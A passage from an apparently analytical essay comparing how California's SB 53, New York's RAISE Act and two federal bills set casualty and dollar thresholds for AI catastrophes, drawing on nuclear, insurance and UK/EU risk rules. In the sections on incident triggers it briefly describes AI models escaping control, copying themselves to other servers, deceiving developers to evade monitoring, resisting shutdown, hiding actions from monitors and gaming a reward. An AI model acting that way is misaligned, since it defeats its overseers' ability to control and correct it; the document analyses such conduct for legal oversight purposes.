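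The casualty threshold is death or "serious injury" to more than 50 people. An explosion that badly burned 51 people would meet it even if they all survived. The committee's synopsis shortens this to "more than 50 deaths", which makes the threshold sound higher than it is. The statute doesn't define "serious injury".

The alternative threshold is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data could count, but a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't. Without that exception, a minor hack could qualify as a catastrophe if bad publicity cut the company's share value by more than $1 billion.

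All the harm must arise from a "single incident". An earlier version of the bill, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in July 2025, also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct". Deleting that phrase matters most for slow or scattered harms. If a model acting alone defrauded 600,000 people of $2,000 each over a year, for a total of $1.2 billion, the fraud would clearly be a scheme, but a developer could argue that it was 600,000 separate incidents.

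### Three routes to catastrophe

SB 53 counts harm only if the incident involves a model doing one of three things, one of which is providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The committee reasoned that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model can synthesize that information and guide the user through making a pathogen.

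"Expert-level" presumably describes the quality of the help, which may be the wrong thing to measure. A model that corrects a beginner's basic laboratory mistakes could do more to make an attack possible than one that answers a specialist's hardest question.

SB 53 also covers a model that carries out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The July version included any capability to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. Without the word "assist", this provision may not cover an attack in which a criminal closely supervises a model while it disables a hospital network, regardless of how many patients die. The provision also covers unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, whereas the July list included any "serious or violent felony".

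The shorter list leaves out many accidents. Suppose a model running a chemical plant makes a reckless mistake that kills 60 workers. A human manager who made the same mistake might be guilty of manslaughter, which isn't on the list. The deaths would count only if a court considered the recklessness extreme enough for murder, or if the model had also evaded someone's control.

The remaining route is evading the control of the developer or user, which has no further conditions. A model that copied itself onto a stranger's server would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether one that ignored an instruction to stop and kept working for another ten minutes would. This vagueness is less serious because the evasion has to be part of an incident that could pass one of the casualty or damage figures.

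### What SB 53 leaves out

The most important exclusion is for information that is publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A recipe that a model repeats from a textbook therefore doesn't count, but a protocol that it assembles from 40 scientific papers probably does, because no single paper contains it in a similar form. Since the other source can't be a foundation model, a developer can't argue that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer.

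SB 53 also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, which keeps California from regulating military operations through its definition of catastrophe. Another exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model didn't materially contribute, but this adds little because the definition already requires a material contribution.

### What the definition triggers

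The definition of catastrophic risk mostly determines what developers must write about. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the capability thresholds they use to identify them. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

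SB 53 doesn't prescribe how safe a model has to be. Its ban on misleading statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that honestly estimates 40 casualties in a scenario that later kills 70 people has probably not broken the law. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $1 million each.

Incident reports have a much lower threshold. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control, if it causes death or bodily injury to even one person. The July version would have required developers to report theft of the weights even if nobody was hurt. Under the amended clause, if a foreign government copied a leading model, the developer would not have to report it until somebody was hurt.

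Developers must also report harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". It isn't clear whether that harm must itself pass the threshold. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to build a weapon that could kill thousands, but it misfires and kills six. The state could argue that a catastrophic risk had materialized, while the developer could argue that it hadn't, because six deaths are below the threshold.

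The remaining reportable event is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception is reportable even if nobody is hurt, but it must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". This is a sensible way to use a harm threshold for early warning, because it connects a harmless event to the disaster it might precede.

### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a higher casualty threshold and stronger duties. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary, says that "critical harm" under the bill starts at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at $1 billion in damage to money or property rights. The bill barred developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of that harm.

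An earlier print from the New York State Senate covered certain crimes by a model acting with "limited human intervention", but the version that passed narrowed this to "no meaningful human intervention". The difference could matter to a company whose employee glances at an AI agent's work once an hour, because that is limited intervention but arguably more than none.

The earlier print also covered harm inflicted by another person, for which a developer would be responsible only if its activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". SB 53 has no comparable explanation of a material contribution. "Substantially" is still a matter of degree, but under the earlier wording a court would at least have to consider what the attacker could have done without the model.

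Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with the legislature. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that language from California's law replaced much of the original text, although several provisions survived. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the changes replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk" and lowered the casualty threshold from 100 or more to more than 50.

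The Act's coverage also changed. It originally applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that both states now use the same compute threshold and, for the heavier duties, the same revenue threshold.

New York halved its casualty threshold but narrowed the definition in other ways. The original covered crimes involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence, so the reckless mistake at the chemical plant would have qualified if it had killed 100 people. The revised version uses California's list of crimes, under which the same mistake might not qualify even if it killed 300. It also requires the harm to come from a single incident.

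### The FRONTIER Act's changes to the routes

Representative Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies most of SB 53's definition, including both figures and the single-incident requirement. It also changes the routes, which matters more than a modest change to the figures would.

The bill adds cyber weapons to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. A criminal who uses a model to write malware could therefore create a catastrophic risk even while supervising every step, a case that California left out when it dropped "assist". The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", so it's unclear whether the term includes tools that both attackers and security firms use. The harm figures would still exclude most ordinary hacking tools.

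The bill also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance that is "not publicly available". This is better where simple but hard-to-find advice would help an attacker, and it removes the need to decide what counts as expert.

But the new phrase fits badly with the exclusion for public information, which the bill takes from SB 53. Under the exclusion, information doesn't become public just because another foundation model provides it, while the weapons route has no such qualification. If a free chatbot already gives users a dangerous protocol, the developer of a second chatbot could argue that its identical help is publicly available and so falls outside the route. On that reading, the first careless release would weaken the law for every later model. A court might avoid this result by reading the two provisions together, but Congress could prevent the argument by repeating "from a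 source other than a foundation model" in the weapons route.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report more kinds of incidents than SB 53 does. They would have to report the theft of model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was injured, and they would have 72 hours to report instead of 15 days.

### Using the same figures for emergency orders

The largest difference is in what the figures can trigger. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to a summary from Representative Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation would be a crime.

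The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, "imminent" might add almost nothing to "catastrophic risk", because a risk is a possibility of harm, and that possibility can be present today even if the harm is years away. Congress probably meant to require that the harm itself be close, which "a risk of catastrophic harm in the near future" would express better.

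The procedure partly offsets this weakness. The Secretary would need to describe the circumstances creating the risk, give the factual basis for a final order and state what would end it. An order could restrict a particular use or group of users instead of the whole model. The Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing.

California uses the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion in a law that requires companies to publish documents. In the federal bill, the same figures would help decide whether the government could shut a product down. A developer that disagreed with the government's forecast would have to write some extra pages under California's law, but could lose months of revenue under the federal bill, where the Secretary makes the forecast. The figures may suit both purposes, but California's use of them isn't enough to justify using them in the federal bill.

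The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, such as transparency and incident reporting on catastrophic risk. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as closely related state statutes that the clause targets. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's compute and financial thresholds for coverage, but only Congress could change the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds.

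### Ten deaths, or none

Representative Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would mostly apply to events that have already happened. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. It would cover only systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million, and only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

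A covered incident can be any of the following, as long as it occurs outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damages
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario"

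The numerical clause has lower thresholds than SB 53 but is harder to meet in some respects. It doesn't count injuries, so an accident that kills nine people and paralyzes 200 would qualify only if it caused enough economic damage. The system's conduct must also cause the harm, whereas SB 53 requires only a material contribution. If a terrorist uses a chatbot's advice to poison a water supply, the developer could argue that the terrorist caused the deaths. "Economic damages" is broader than property damage, though, and could include the sales that shops lose during a long outage.

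The bill doesn't limit harmful conduct to weapons or a list of crimes, so a fatal mistake by a system running a chemical plant would qualify if it caused 10 deaths. No one would have to decide whether a human would have been guilty of murder. For accidents, this is a clear improvement on SB 53.

The other triggers don't require a minimum amount of harm. A loss-of-control scenario occurs when the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. But the general definition could also cover much less serious behavior, such as a customer service agent learning to end difficult calls early because its operator rewarded it for short ones.

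Concealment is similarly broad. A coding agent that deleted a log file and didn't mention it might be hiding an action from a monitoring system or might have made an ordinary error. A company with millions of users could have many such events every day, and it would have to report each covered incident within 15 days. Officials might receive so many trivial reports that they missed a serious one.

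There is good reason to include events that haven't hurt anyone, since a government that waited for 10 deaths before acting against an escaped model might have lost its best chance to contain it. The bill also requires any order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so the Secretary couldn't properly shut down a major model over one deleted log. But this requirement limits only the response. The deleted log would still be a covered incident, so the company would have to report it and an official would decide what to do next.

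The bill would solve much of this problem by borrowing SB 53's approach to deception. It could require that concealment or a loss of control show a materially greater risk of at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Officials could still act early, but they would have to explain what disaster the event showed to be more likely.

The scope of the exclusion for testing is also unclear. Suppose a model breaks out of a test environment and attacks an unrelated company. The developer could argue that the incident occurred during structured testing, while the government could argue that the testing ended when the model left the environment. The bill describes red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a "controlled environment", which supports the government's reading. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company facing a fine of up to $20 million a day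 for defying an order would have a strong incentive to argue that the exclusion applies. SB 53 has a narrower exception, for deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

### Why 50 people and $1 billion?

The California committee did not derive the figures in either of its analyses. In July 2025, when SB 53's threshold was 100 people, the committee wrote that the "high threshold" captured "only the most dire situations". This explains why the figure is large, but 200 or 1,000 would have served the same purpose.

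By September the casualty figure had fallen to 50. The later analysis lists the amendments that had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, including a higher revenue threshold, lower penalties and the removal of independent audits. The analysis doesn't explain the lower casualty figure, which widened the bill. Because the $1 billion damage figure stayed the same, the change also doubled the amount of damage that the law treats as equivalent to one casualty.

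Both analyses introduce the definition with advice from an expert group that Newsom convened after his veto. The group recommended focusing on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. This advice supports the exclusion for public information and perhaps the list of routes, but it doesn't help in choosing between a threshold of 50 people and one of 500.

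The committee briefly explained some of the bill's other figures, so readers can check where they came from, but it gave no similar explanation for the casualty or damage figures. In July it noted that the compute threshold matched one in SB 1047 and was ten times the EU's, and that Anthropic had recently referred to the $100 million revenue threshold in its transparency proposal.

New York's reason for adopting the 50-person threshold is easier to find, since the amendments replaced much of its act's text with California's. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* described the two states as largely converging on one framework. Uniform definitions save developers from preparing different risk assessments for each state, which is a good reason to copy a figure but not evidence that the figure is right. The FRONTIER Act's summary repeats California's figures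 without explaining them, and the text of the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't explain its threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million.

The figures can be useful without a derivation, since choosing them is largely a value judgment. But legislators can still give reasons for their choice. They could compare the threshold with past disasters, or explain what size of attack would overwhelm ordinary emergency services. Without such reasons, a later legislature can't tell whether a change in circumstances calls for a different number.

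### Are the figures too high or too low?

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it. These industry groups criticized almost everything around the bill's figures, but they don't dispute the figures of 50 people and $1 billion in the excerpts from their letter in the September analysis.

The groups did complain that part of the bill was "inherently subjective". That part protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and the groups argued that researchers often disagree about what is risky. The criticism is fair because the casualty figure doesn't settle how likely the harm must be. But a strict numerical test would serve whistleblowers badly, because an employee who notices missing safeguards may have good reason for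 alarm and no way to estimate the casualties.

The same groups objected that SB 53 reserves its main duties for large companies, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that smaller developers can build powerful models. The governor's expert group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The legislature responded by keeping lighter duties for every frontier developer and having a state department recommend changes to the law's coverage each year.

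The groups also wanted developers to have no duties over models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified. That dispute is about the phrase "materially contribute". If an outsider removes a model's safeguards and uses it in an attack, the original developer supplied most of the capability but didn't make it accessible. Changing the casualty figure wouldn't help decide whether the developer's contribution was material.

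Opponents of New York's RAISE Act said it would burden 9,000 startups. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, replied that none of them would have to do anything. Even a low harm threshold would matter little to most startups, because they never train a model large enough for the law to cover.

The threshold of 50 people is arguably too high. A nerve agent attack that killed 12 people and seriously injured 30 would fall below it, yet would be among the worst crimes of its decade, and most people would want the law to treat an AI model's part in it as grave. The sponsors' best answer is that under SB 53 even a single injury can trigger an incident report if it follows a theft of weights or a loss of control. But if the attacker was an ordinary customer, neither clause would apply, and the developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialized.

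Whether 50 deaths is too low a threshold depends on what it triggers. For a published risk assessment, a low threshold mostly means more scenarios to consider, and the committee's remark about capturing only dire situations adequately answers the objection. That answer is less adequate for the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. A widely used model might help prevent more than 50 deaths in hospitals while creating a small risk of causing as many elsewhere, so suspending it could do more harm than good. Raising the threshold to 500 would make such cases rarer, but it would also prevent the government from acting on a likely attack that threatened 200 people.

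## How should deaths, injuries and money be counted?

Most of the AI texts that give figures set one threshold for deaths or injuries and another for dollar losses, and meeting either is enough. Each pair implies a comparison between lives and money, whether or not the drafters intended one. Federal agencies make such comparisons using a standard figure called the value of a statistical life.

### The value of a statistical life

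The value of a statistical life is the amount of money a government assigns to preventing one expected death, so that it can compare that benefit with the cost. It isn't the price of any particular person's life. Economists estimate it from what people will pay, or give up in wages, for small reductions in their risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

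That is the current figure for analyses with a 2025 base year in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life* (Houser and Sunstein, 2024) noted that the Department of Homeland Security, which would issue shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act, relied on the same guidance.

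The Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed in 2023 to double the value of a statistical life for children, but the economist Kip Viscusi saw "no sound rationale" for its approach, according to a 2026 notice on GovInfo. The AI statutes avoid this dispute by counting every victim once.

Dividing each text's sum of money by its number of people gives the exchange rate it implies.

| Text | Threshold pair | Dollars per casualty | Share of $14.2 million |
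|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act | $1 billion; 50 people killed or seriously injured | $20 million | 141% |
| RAISE Act as passed | $1 billion; 100 people killed or seriously injured | $10 million | 70% |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million; 10 deaths | $10 million | 70% |

The official value lies between the two rates. To match it, a law with a $1 billion monetary threshold would need a death threshold of about 70, and a law with a threshold of 50 deaths would need a monetary threshold of $710 million.

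The pairs don't have to match the official value, which reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. A legislature may reasonably care more about 50 deaths in one attack than about 50 deaths in separate car accidents, because an attack can overwhelm hospitals and frighten people who were nowhere near it. That would justify a rate above $14.2 million, although nothing in California's bill analyses suggests that the legislature reasoned this way.

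The money threshold is also meant to cover disasters that destroy a great deal but kill few people. PreventionWeb's *Climate risk index 2026* attributes more than 832,000 deaths and nearly $4.5 trillion in direct losses to extreme weather between 1995 and 2024, or about $5.4 million per death. At that ratio, a disaster would have caused about $270 million in damage by the time it had killed 50 people, so it would reach SB 53's casualty threshold well before its money threshold. The ratio for a cyberattack might be very different.

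A bigger problem than the exchange rate is that harm counted toward one threshold doesn't count toward the other. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million in property would meet neither of SB 53's thresholds, while one that destroyed $1.1 billion in property and hurt nobody would meet the property threshold. A drafter could fix this by adding the percentages of each threshold that an attack reaches and applying the law when the total exceeds 100%. The first attack would total 170%, with 80% from deaths and 90% from property damage.

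### Deaths, injuries and the passage of time

SB 53 gives a serious injury the same weight as a death. If a serious injury were only a tenth as bad, 51 deaths would come to $724 million at the official rate and 51 serious injuries to $72 million, yet either would meet the threshold. One practical advantage of counting them equally is that officials don't have to wait to learn which of the injured survive. But lawyers could argue over whether an injury such as a broken wrist is serious.

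Nuclear law has a more exact test. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, victims of an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" don't have to prove that the operator was negligent, though they still have to prove their losses and what caused them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must first find both a substantial release of radiation and substantial damage outside the site. eCFR's *§ 140.85 Criterion II* (1968) lists three findings, any of which makes the damage substantial:

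- five or more people have died or gone to hospital within 30 days, with objective clinical evidence of injury from the hazardous material
- one person has suffered, or probably will suffer, at least $2.5 million in damage, or everyone together at least $5 million
- at least 50 people have suffered, or probably will suffer, $5,000 or more each, with a total of at least $1 million

Hospital admission is a good test for counting injuries because hospitals record it at the time, and the requirement for clinical evidence excludes people who are only worried. It would work badly in a pandemic, when full hospitals send sick people home and the count misses more people as the disaster gets worse. An AI statute could address this by also counting injuries that would normally require admission.

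The 30-day limit excludes cancers that radiation may cause years later. The advocacy group Public Citizen had petitioned over the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. In Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary*, its analyst James Riccio said bitterly that the denial would bring little comfort to neighbors "now battling cancers". A 30-day test would not count those cancers, whether or not the accident caused them.

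The rule also lets the Commission count financial losses that will probably occur, but only deaths and hospital admissions that have already occurred. An engineered pathogen might infect thousands of people before many of them fell ill, so the law would need to allow forecasts of deaths too. Removing the time limit without allowing forecasts would delay the decision until the deaths had occurred.

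### Harm that a quick response prevented

A casualty count can make a dangerous event look minor when the emergency response is good. Suppose someone releases a pathogen in an airport, and health officials trace and treat 200 infected passengers, of whom three die. The event falls far below a threshold of 50 deaths only because the response was quick.

The nuclear rules count exposure as well as injury. The radiation test, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), covers people who "were, could have been, or might be exposed" to more than a set dose (20 rem for the whole body). An accident can therefore meet the test even if people were evacuated, since officials can calculate the dose that someone would have received by staying.

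The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) applied this test to Three Mile Island, where the governor had advised some people within five miles to leave. Its staff estimated the dose for a hypothetical person who always moved to wherever the radiation was highest. Even that dose was too low, so the Commission ruled that the accident wasn't an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The largest dose a real person received was probably about 0.075 rem. The Commission made no explicit finding on damage because the accident had already failed the radiation test.

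Averted harm is harder to estimate for AI than for radiation. Physicists can calculate the radiation dose at an empty house, but nobody could say with similar confidence how many patients would have died if a hospital had taken another six hours to restore its network. Averted harm also shouldn't count in every kind of clause. Including it in a reporting duty would help officials learn from near misses, but including it in a penalty would give a developer less reason to shut its model down quickly, because the fine would be the same whether or not the shutdown saved anyone.

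### One incident or many?

SB 53's thresholds apply to a "single incident", which the statute doesn't define. If a model used the same software flaw to attack ten hospitals in a month, and six patients died at each, the state would count one incident with 60 deaths, while the developer would count ten incidents with six deaths each.

The nuclear rules define an event as "one or more related happenings", which would probably favor the state. Applying them also meant deciding when an event ends. At Three Mile Island, the Commission's staff treated everything from March 28 to May 9, 1979 as one accident, ending it there because discharges had returned to permitted levels by then. Any later release above those levels would have been a separate incident.

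The word "related" could be too broad for AI. All frauds committed with the same chatbot are related in some sense, and a year of them might total $1 billion. A drafter could require that harms share an attacker, a plan or a fault in the model, and could close the incident after 30 days without new harm. This rule would combine the ten hospital attacks but not the otherwise unrelated frauds.

### Which losses count?

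Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the federal government shares insurers' losses from an attack that the Treasury Secretary certifies as an act of terrorism. The Secretary can't certify an attack unless property and casualty insurance losses exceed $5 million in total. The U.S. Treasury's *The Process for Certifying an “Act of Terrorism”* (2015) acknowledges that the Act doesn't define "losses". A policyholder might count everything victims claim, while an insurer might count what it has paid plus what it has set aside for later claims.

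The bombing killed three people and injured more than 260, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Treasury & Risk (2014) quoted a representative of the insurance broker Marsh as saying that insurers had so far paid $23 million for health care and $2.5 million for property. The total was about five times the threshold, but the property payments alone were half of it.

The Treasury never certified the attack. Claims Journal (2023) attributes this to insured losses below $5 million, but Insurance Journal reports that the industry and the public never learned the reason. Insurers told GAO (2020), Congress's audit office, that they were confused, because they clearly regarded the bombing as terrorism. If Claims Journal is right, an attack with more than 260 casualties failed a test of severity because its insured losses were too low.

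SB 53's phrase "damage to, or loss of, property" could produce similar results when applied to a cyberattack. Two past events show the difficulty, although neither involved an AI model.

NotPetya was malware that Russian military hackers released in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world and made their data unrecoverable. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, later confirmed that figure to a journalist, but the government published no detailed method for calculating it. Individual companies gave firmer figures for their own share of the damage. The shipping company Maersk, for example, estimated that it lost up to $300 million.

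Little of Maersk's loss was physical damage. The company had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. Even replacing them all, at hypothetical prices of $1,000 per computer and $10,000 per server, would have cost $85 million. Much of the rest of the loss was business that Maersk missed while it couldn't take bookings or run its terminals normally.

SB 53 covers intangible property, so how much of the White House's $10 billion estimate for NotPetya would count depends mostly on the cost of restoring the destroyed data and software. That cost would pass the law's $1 billion threshold if it made up more than a tenth of the estimate. NotPetya might well meet that test, but the published figures don't separate restoration costs from lost sales.

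The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024 is a harder case. A faulty software update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. It modelled the losses instead of adding up what companies reported. The estimate covers only some of the victims, so the worldwide total was presumably higher.

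Technicians could repair most of the computers by deleting one file, and the data on them generally survived. Delta Air Lines, one of the worst-affected companies, reported about $380 million in lost revenue, mainly from refunds and compensation, and about $170 million in extra costs, mainly for passengers' expenses and crews. None of those losses is damage to property. The state could argue that a company loses its property when it can't use its computers for five days. But during the Covid-19 pandemic, most American courts rejected a similar argument from restaurants that had to close, holding that loss of use wasn't "direct physical loss". SB 53 doesn't include the words "direct" or "physical", so those decisions wouldn't settle the question.

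If an AI system had caused the same outage through unintended conduct, Delta's losses alone would have exceeded the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million in "economic damages". But economic damages are harder to total than property damage. A passenger whose flight is canceled may buy a ticket from another airline, so part of the revenue one company loses goes to another. Adding up every company's losses would overstate the cost to the country.

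The nuclear regulation is a reasonable compromise. It counts the cost of restoring property to use, the loss of its use, its value if restoring it is impractical, and financial losses from sensible protective measures. Under that definition, the loss of use of the idle computers in the CrowdStrike case would count, though lawyers would still argue about whether each refund was part of that loss.

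SB 53 is right to exclude lost share value. A fall in a company's shares partly reflects the repairs, refunds and lawsuits that investors expect, so counting the fall as well as those costs would count some losses twice. The fall can also be temporary. CrowdStrike's shares fell by about a third in the two weeks after the outage, erasing around $25 billion on paper, and regained their old price within a year.

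### Money loses value and crosses borders

The dollar amounts in the nuclear rule date from 1968, and consumer prices have risen roughly ninefold since then. An accident now needs to cause only about a ninth as much real damage to reach $5 million. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said its criteria needed another look and began revising them. In 2000, its staff recommended withdrawing the proposed amendments, according to a Commission paper. A promise to review a figure later is therefore weak protection against inflation.

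A fixed $1 billion threshold also falls relative to the casualty threshold as the official value of a life rises. The U.S. Department of Transportation's 2013 *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* raises that value in step with real incomes as well as prices. It was $9.1 million for 2012 and $14.2 million for 2025, so $1 billion was equivalent to about 110 deaths in 2012 and about 70 in 2025. If the value keeps rising, a threshold that looks high today will become easier to meet with property damage alone. Congress could prevent this by linking the dollar threshold to a price index, or to the value of a statistical life if it wants the two thresholds to stay in proportion.

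Billion-dollar losses are already fairly common. GAO cites federal counts showing that 14 American disasters in 2018 and 27 in 2024 each cost more than $1 billion. Those counts use total economic damage, which is broader than property damage.

A definition can also limit where the harm must occur. The terrorism insurance program covers only attacks that cause damage in the United States, to American airlines or ships, or at American diplomatic missions. SB 53's definition doesn't specify where the victims or property must be, so a developer could argue that the state legislature meant only harm in the United States. If a court agreed, the losses counted from an attack like NotPetya could be considerably smaller, because NotPetya began in Ukraine and did much of its damage in other countries. There is little reason to leave foreign victims out of a risk assessment, since an attack that an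 American model makes possible abroad could later happen in the United States.

### The British bands

The British government avoids a single threshold by grading harm in bands. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), a public version of its classified risk assessment, gives these examples:

| Impact level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
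| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

Casualties in the register include illness, injury and effects on mental health. The upper limits for casualties are about twice those for deaths, so a casualty in effect counts about half as much as a death. Some of the casualty bands overlap by a person or two, which hardly matters in a planning document but would in a statute.

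SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe is moderate on this scale, because 50 deaths and $1 billion (roughly £750 million) both fall in level 3. Both of the AI Kill Switch Act's figures fall in level 2. By British standards, then, the death and money thresholds within each American pair are more consistent with each other than the pairs' different ratios of dollars to deaths suggest. The 2026 edition of the National Risk Register appears to keep the same limits for level 3, judging by the figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

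The implied value of a life also changes between bands, because each step up multiplies the deaths by about five but the money by ten. It rises from about £1.25 million at the top of level 1, where eight deaths correspond to about £10 million, to about £10 million at the top of level 4, where 1,000 deaths correspond to about £10 billion. This probably reflects a preference for round numbers more than a theory of value.

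### Poorer places, rights and institutions

Money thresholds give more weight to places where property is expensive. An attack would reach a billion-dollar threshold by destroying 2,000 houses worth $500,000 each, or 20,000 worth $50,000 each. In a poorer area, it would therefore have to destroy ten times as many homes to legally count as a catastrophe, even though residents there may have less insurance and smaller savings.

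The existing statutes also have a casualty threshold, which counts everyone equally when an attack kills people, but it doesn't help 15,000 families who lose cheap houses and survive. The nuclear rule gives damage more weight when many people share it. It ordinarily requires total losses of $5 million, but only $1 million if at least 50 people lose at least $5,000 each. An AI statute could similarly apply when an incident makes a certain number of households homeless, whatever their houses were worth.

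Neither threshold counts harm to rights or institutions, such as a rigged election. The British register scores behavior, security and international relations separately from deaths and economic cost, and the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists a new risk covering threats to democracy. Officials can combine such scores when deciding what to prepare for, but a court couldn't easily fine a company on the basis of a level 4 score for public outrage.

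One reply is that a catastrophe law doesn't have to cover every serious wrong, since election law and civil rights law already exist. This is persuasive for a biased hiring tool, which courts can handle under discrimination law. It is less persuasive for foreign election interference, where the culprits may be out of reach and the developer may be the only party that could have prevented it.

A dollar figure for a stolen election would be meaningless, but a law could instead rely on a fact that people can verify, such as a court annulling the result. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated online campaign. An annulment is as definite as a death count, but it is rare and comes late, so it would suit a penalty better than a duty to report early signs of interference.

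## How can infrastructure failure and damage to national security be measured?

Regulators can measure the loss of an infrastructure service by multiplying the number of people who lose it by the number of hours they go without. If 1,000 people have no running water for three hours, the loss is 3,000 person-hours. National security has no comparable unit, so a statute has to use indirect measures or rely on an official's judgment.

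A measure of lost service would cover some serious attacks that fall below thresholds for deaths and property damage. The attack imagined earlier cut off power to 300,000 homes for two days. It killed no one and caused $200 million in losses, so it would meet neither of SB 53's thresholds. But if the average home has 2.5 people, the residents lost 36 million person-hours of electricity.

### Person-hours in EU chemical safety law

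The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called Seveso III, already measures disruption in person-hours. It covers sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances, and its Annex VI lists the consequences that oblige a member state to notify the European Commission of a major accident. One is an interruption of drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone service that lasts more than two hours and totals at least 1,000 person-hours. Another is evacuating people or confining them indoors for more than two hours, with a threshold of 500 person-hours.

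Any one consequence on the list is enough. The list also includes a single death, €2 million in property damage inside the site or €500,000 outside it, and long-term damage to half a hectare of protected habitat.

The 1,000 person-hour threshold is very low, since a four-hour outage affecting 100 households of 2.5 people would reach it. A low threshold suits a duty to notify, because the Commission loses little by reading about a small accident. It would be far too low for banning an AI model, since a falling tree can cause a power outage of that size.

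The two-hour minimum excludes shorter interruptions, however many people they affect. A 90-minute loss of telephone service for a million people wouldn't count, even though it amounts to 1.5 million person-hours. The minimum makes sense for most services but less sense for emergency calls, because a 90-minute outage can be fatal. Annex VI also doesn't specify whether someone who loses both water and electricity counts once or twice. A drafter who borrowed the measure would need to settle that, because a long blackout often stops water pumps and phone networks too.

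Measuring person-hours also counts every hour without service as equally bad. According to *Critical Risks* (Mittelsteadt, 2024), the official estimate was 246 deaths when ice storms hit the Texas power grid in February 2021, although no resident went without power for more than three days. Some unofficial estimates were up to four times higher. The same outage in mild weather would have meant as many lost person-hours but presumably far fewer deaths. A statute that measured lost service would therefore need a separate threshold for deaths.

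### Megawatts and customers

American electric utilities report major disturbances on Form DOE-417, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*. The current form has 27 criteria, including these:

| Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts of demand for at least 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| Emergency decision to cut off at least 100 megawatts of demand | 1 hour |
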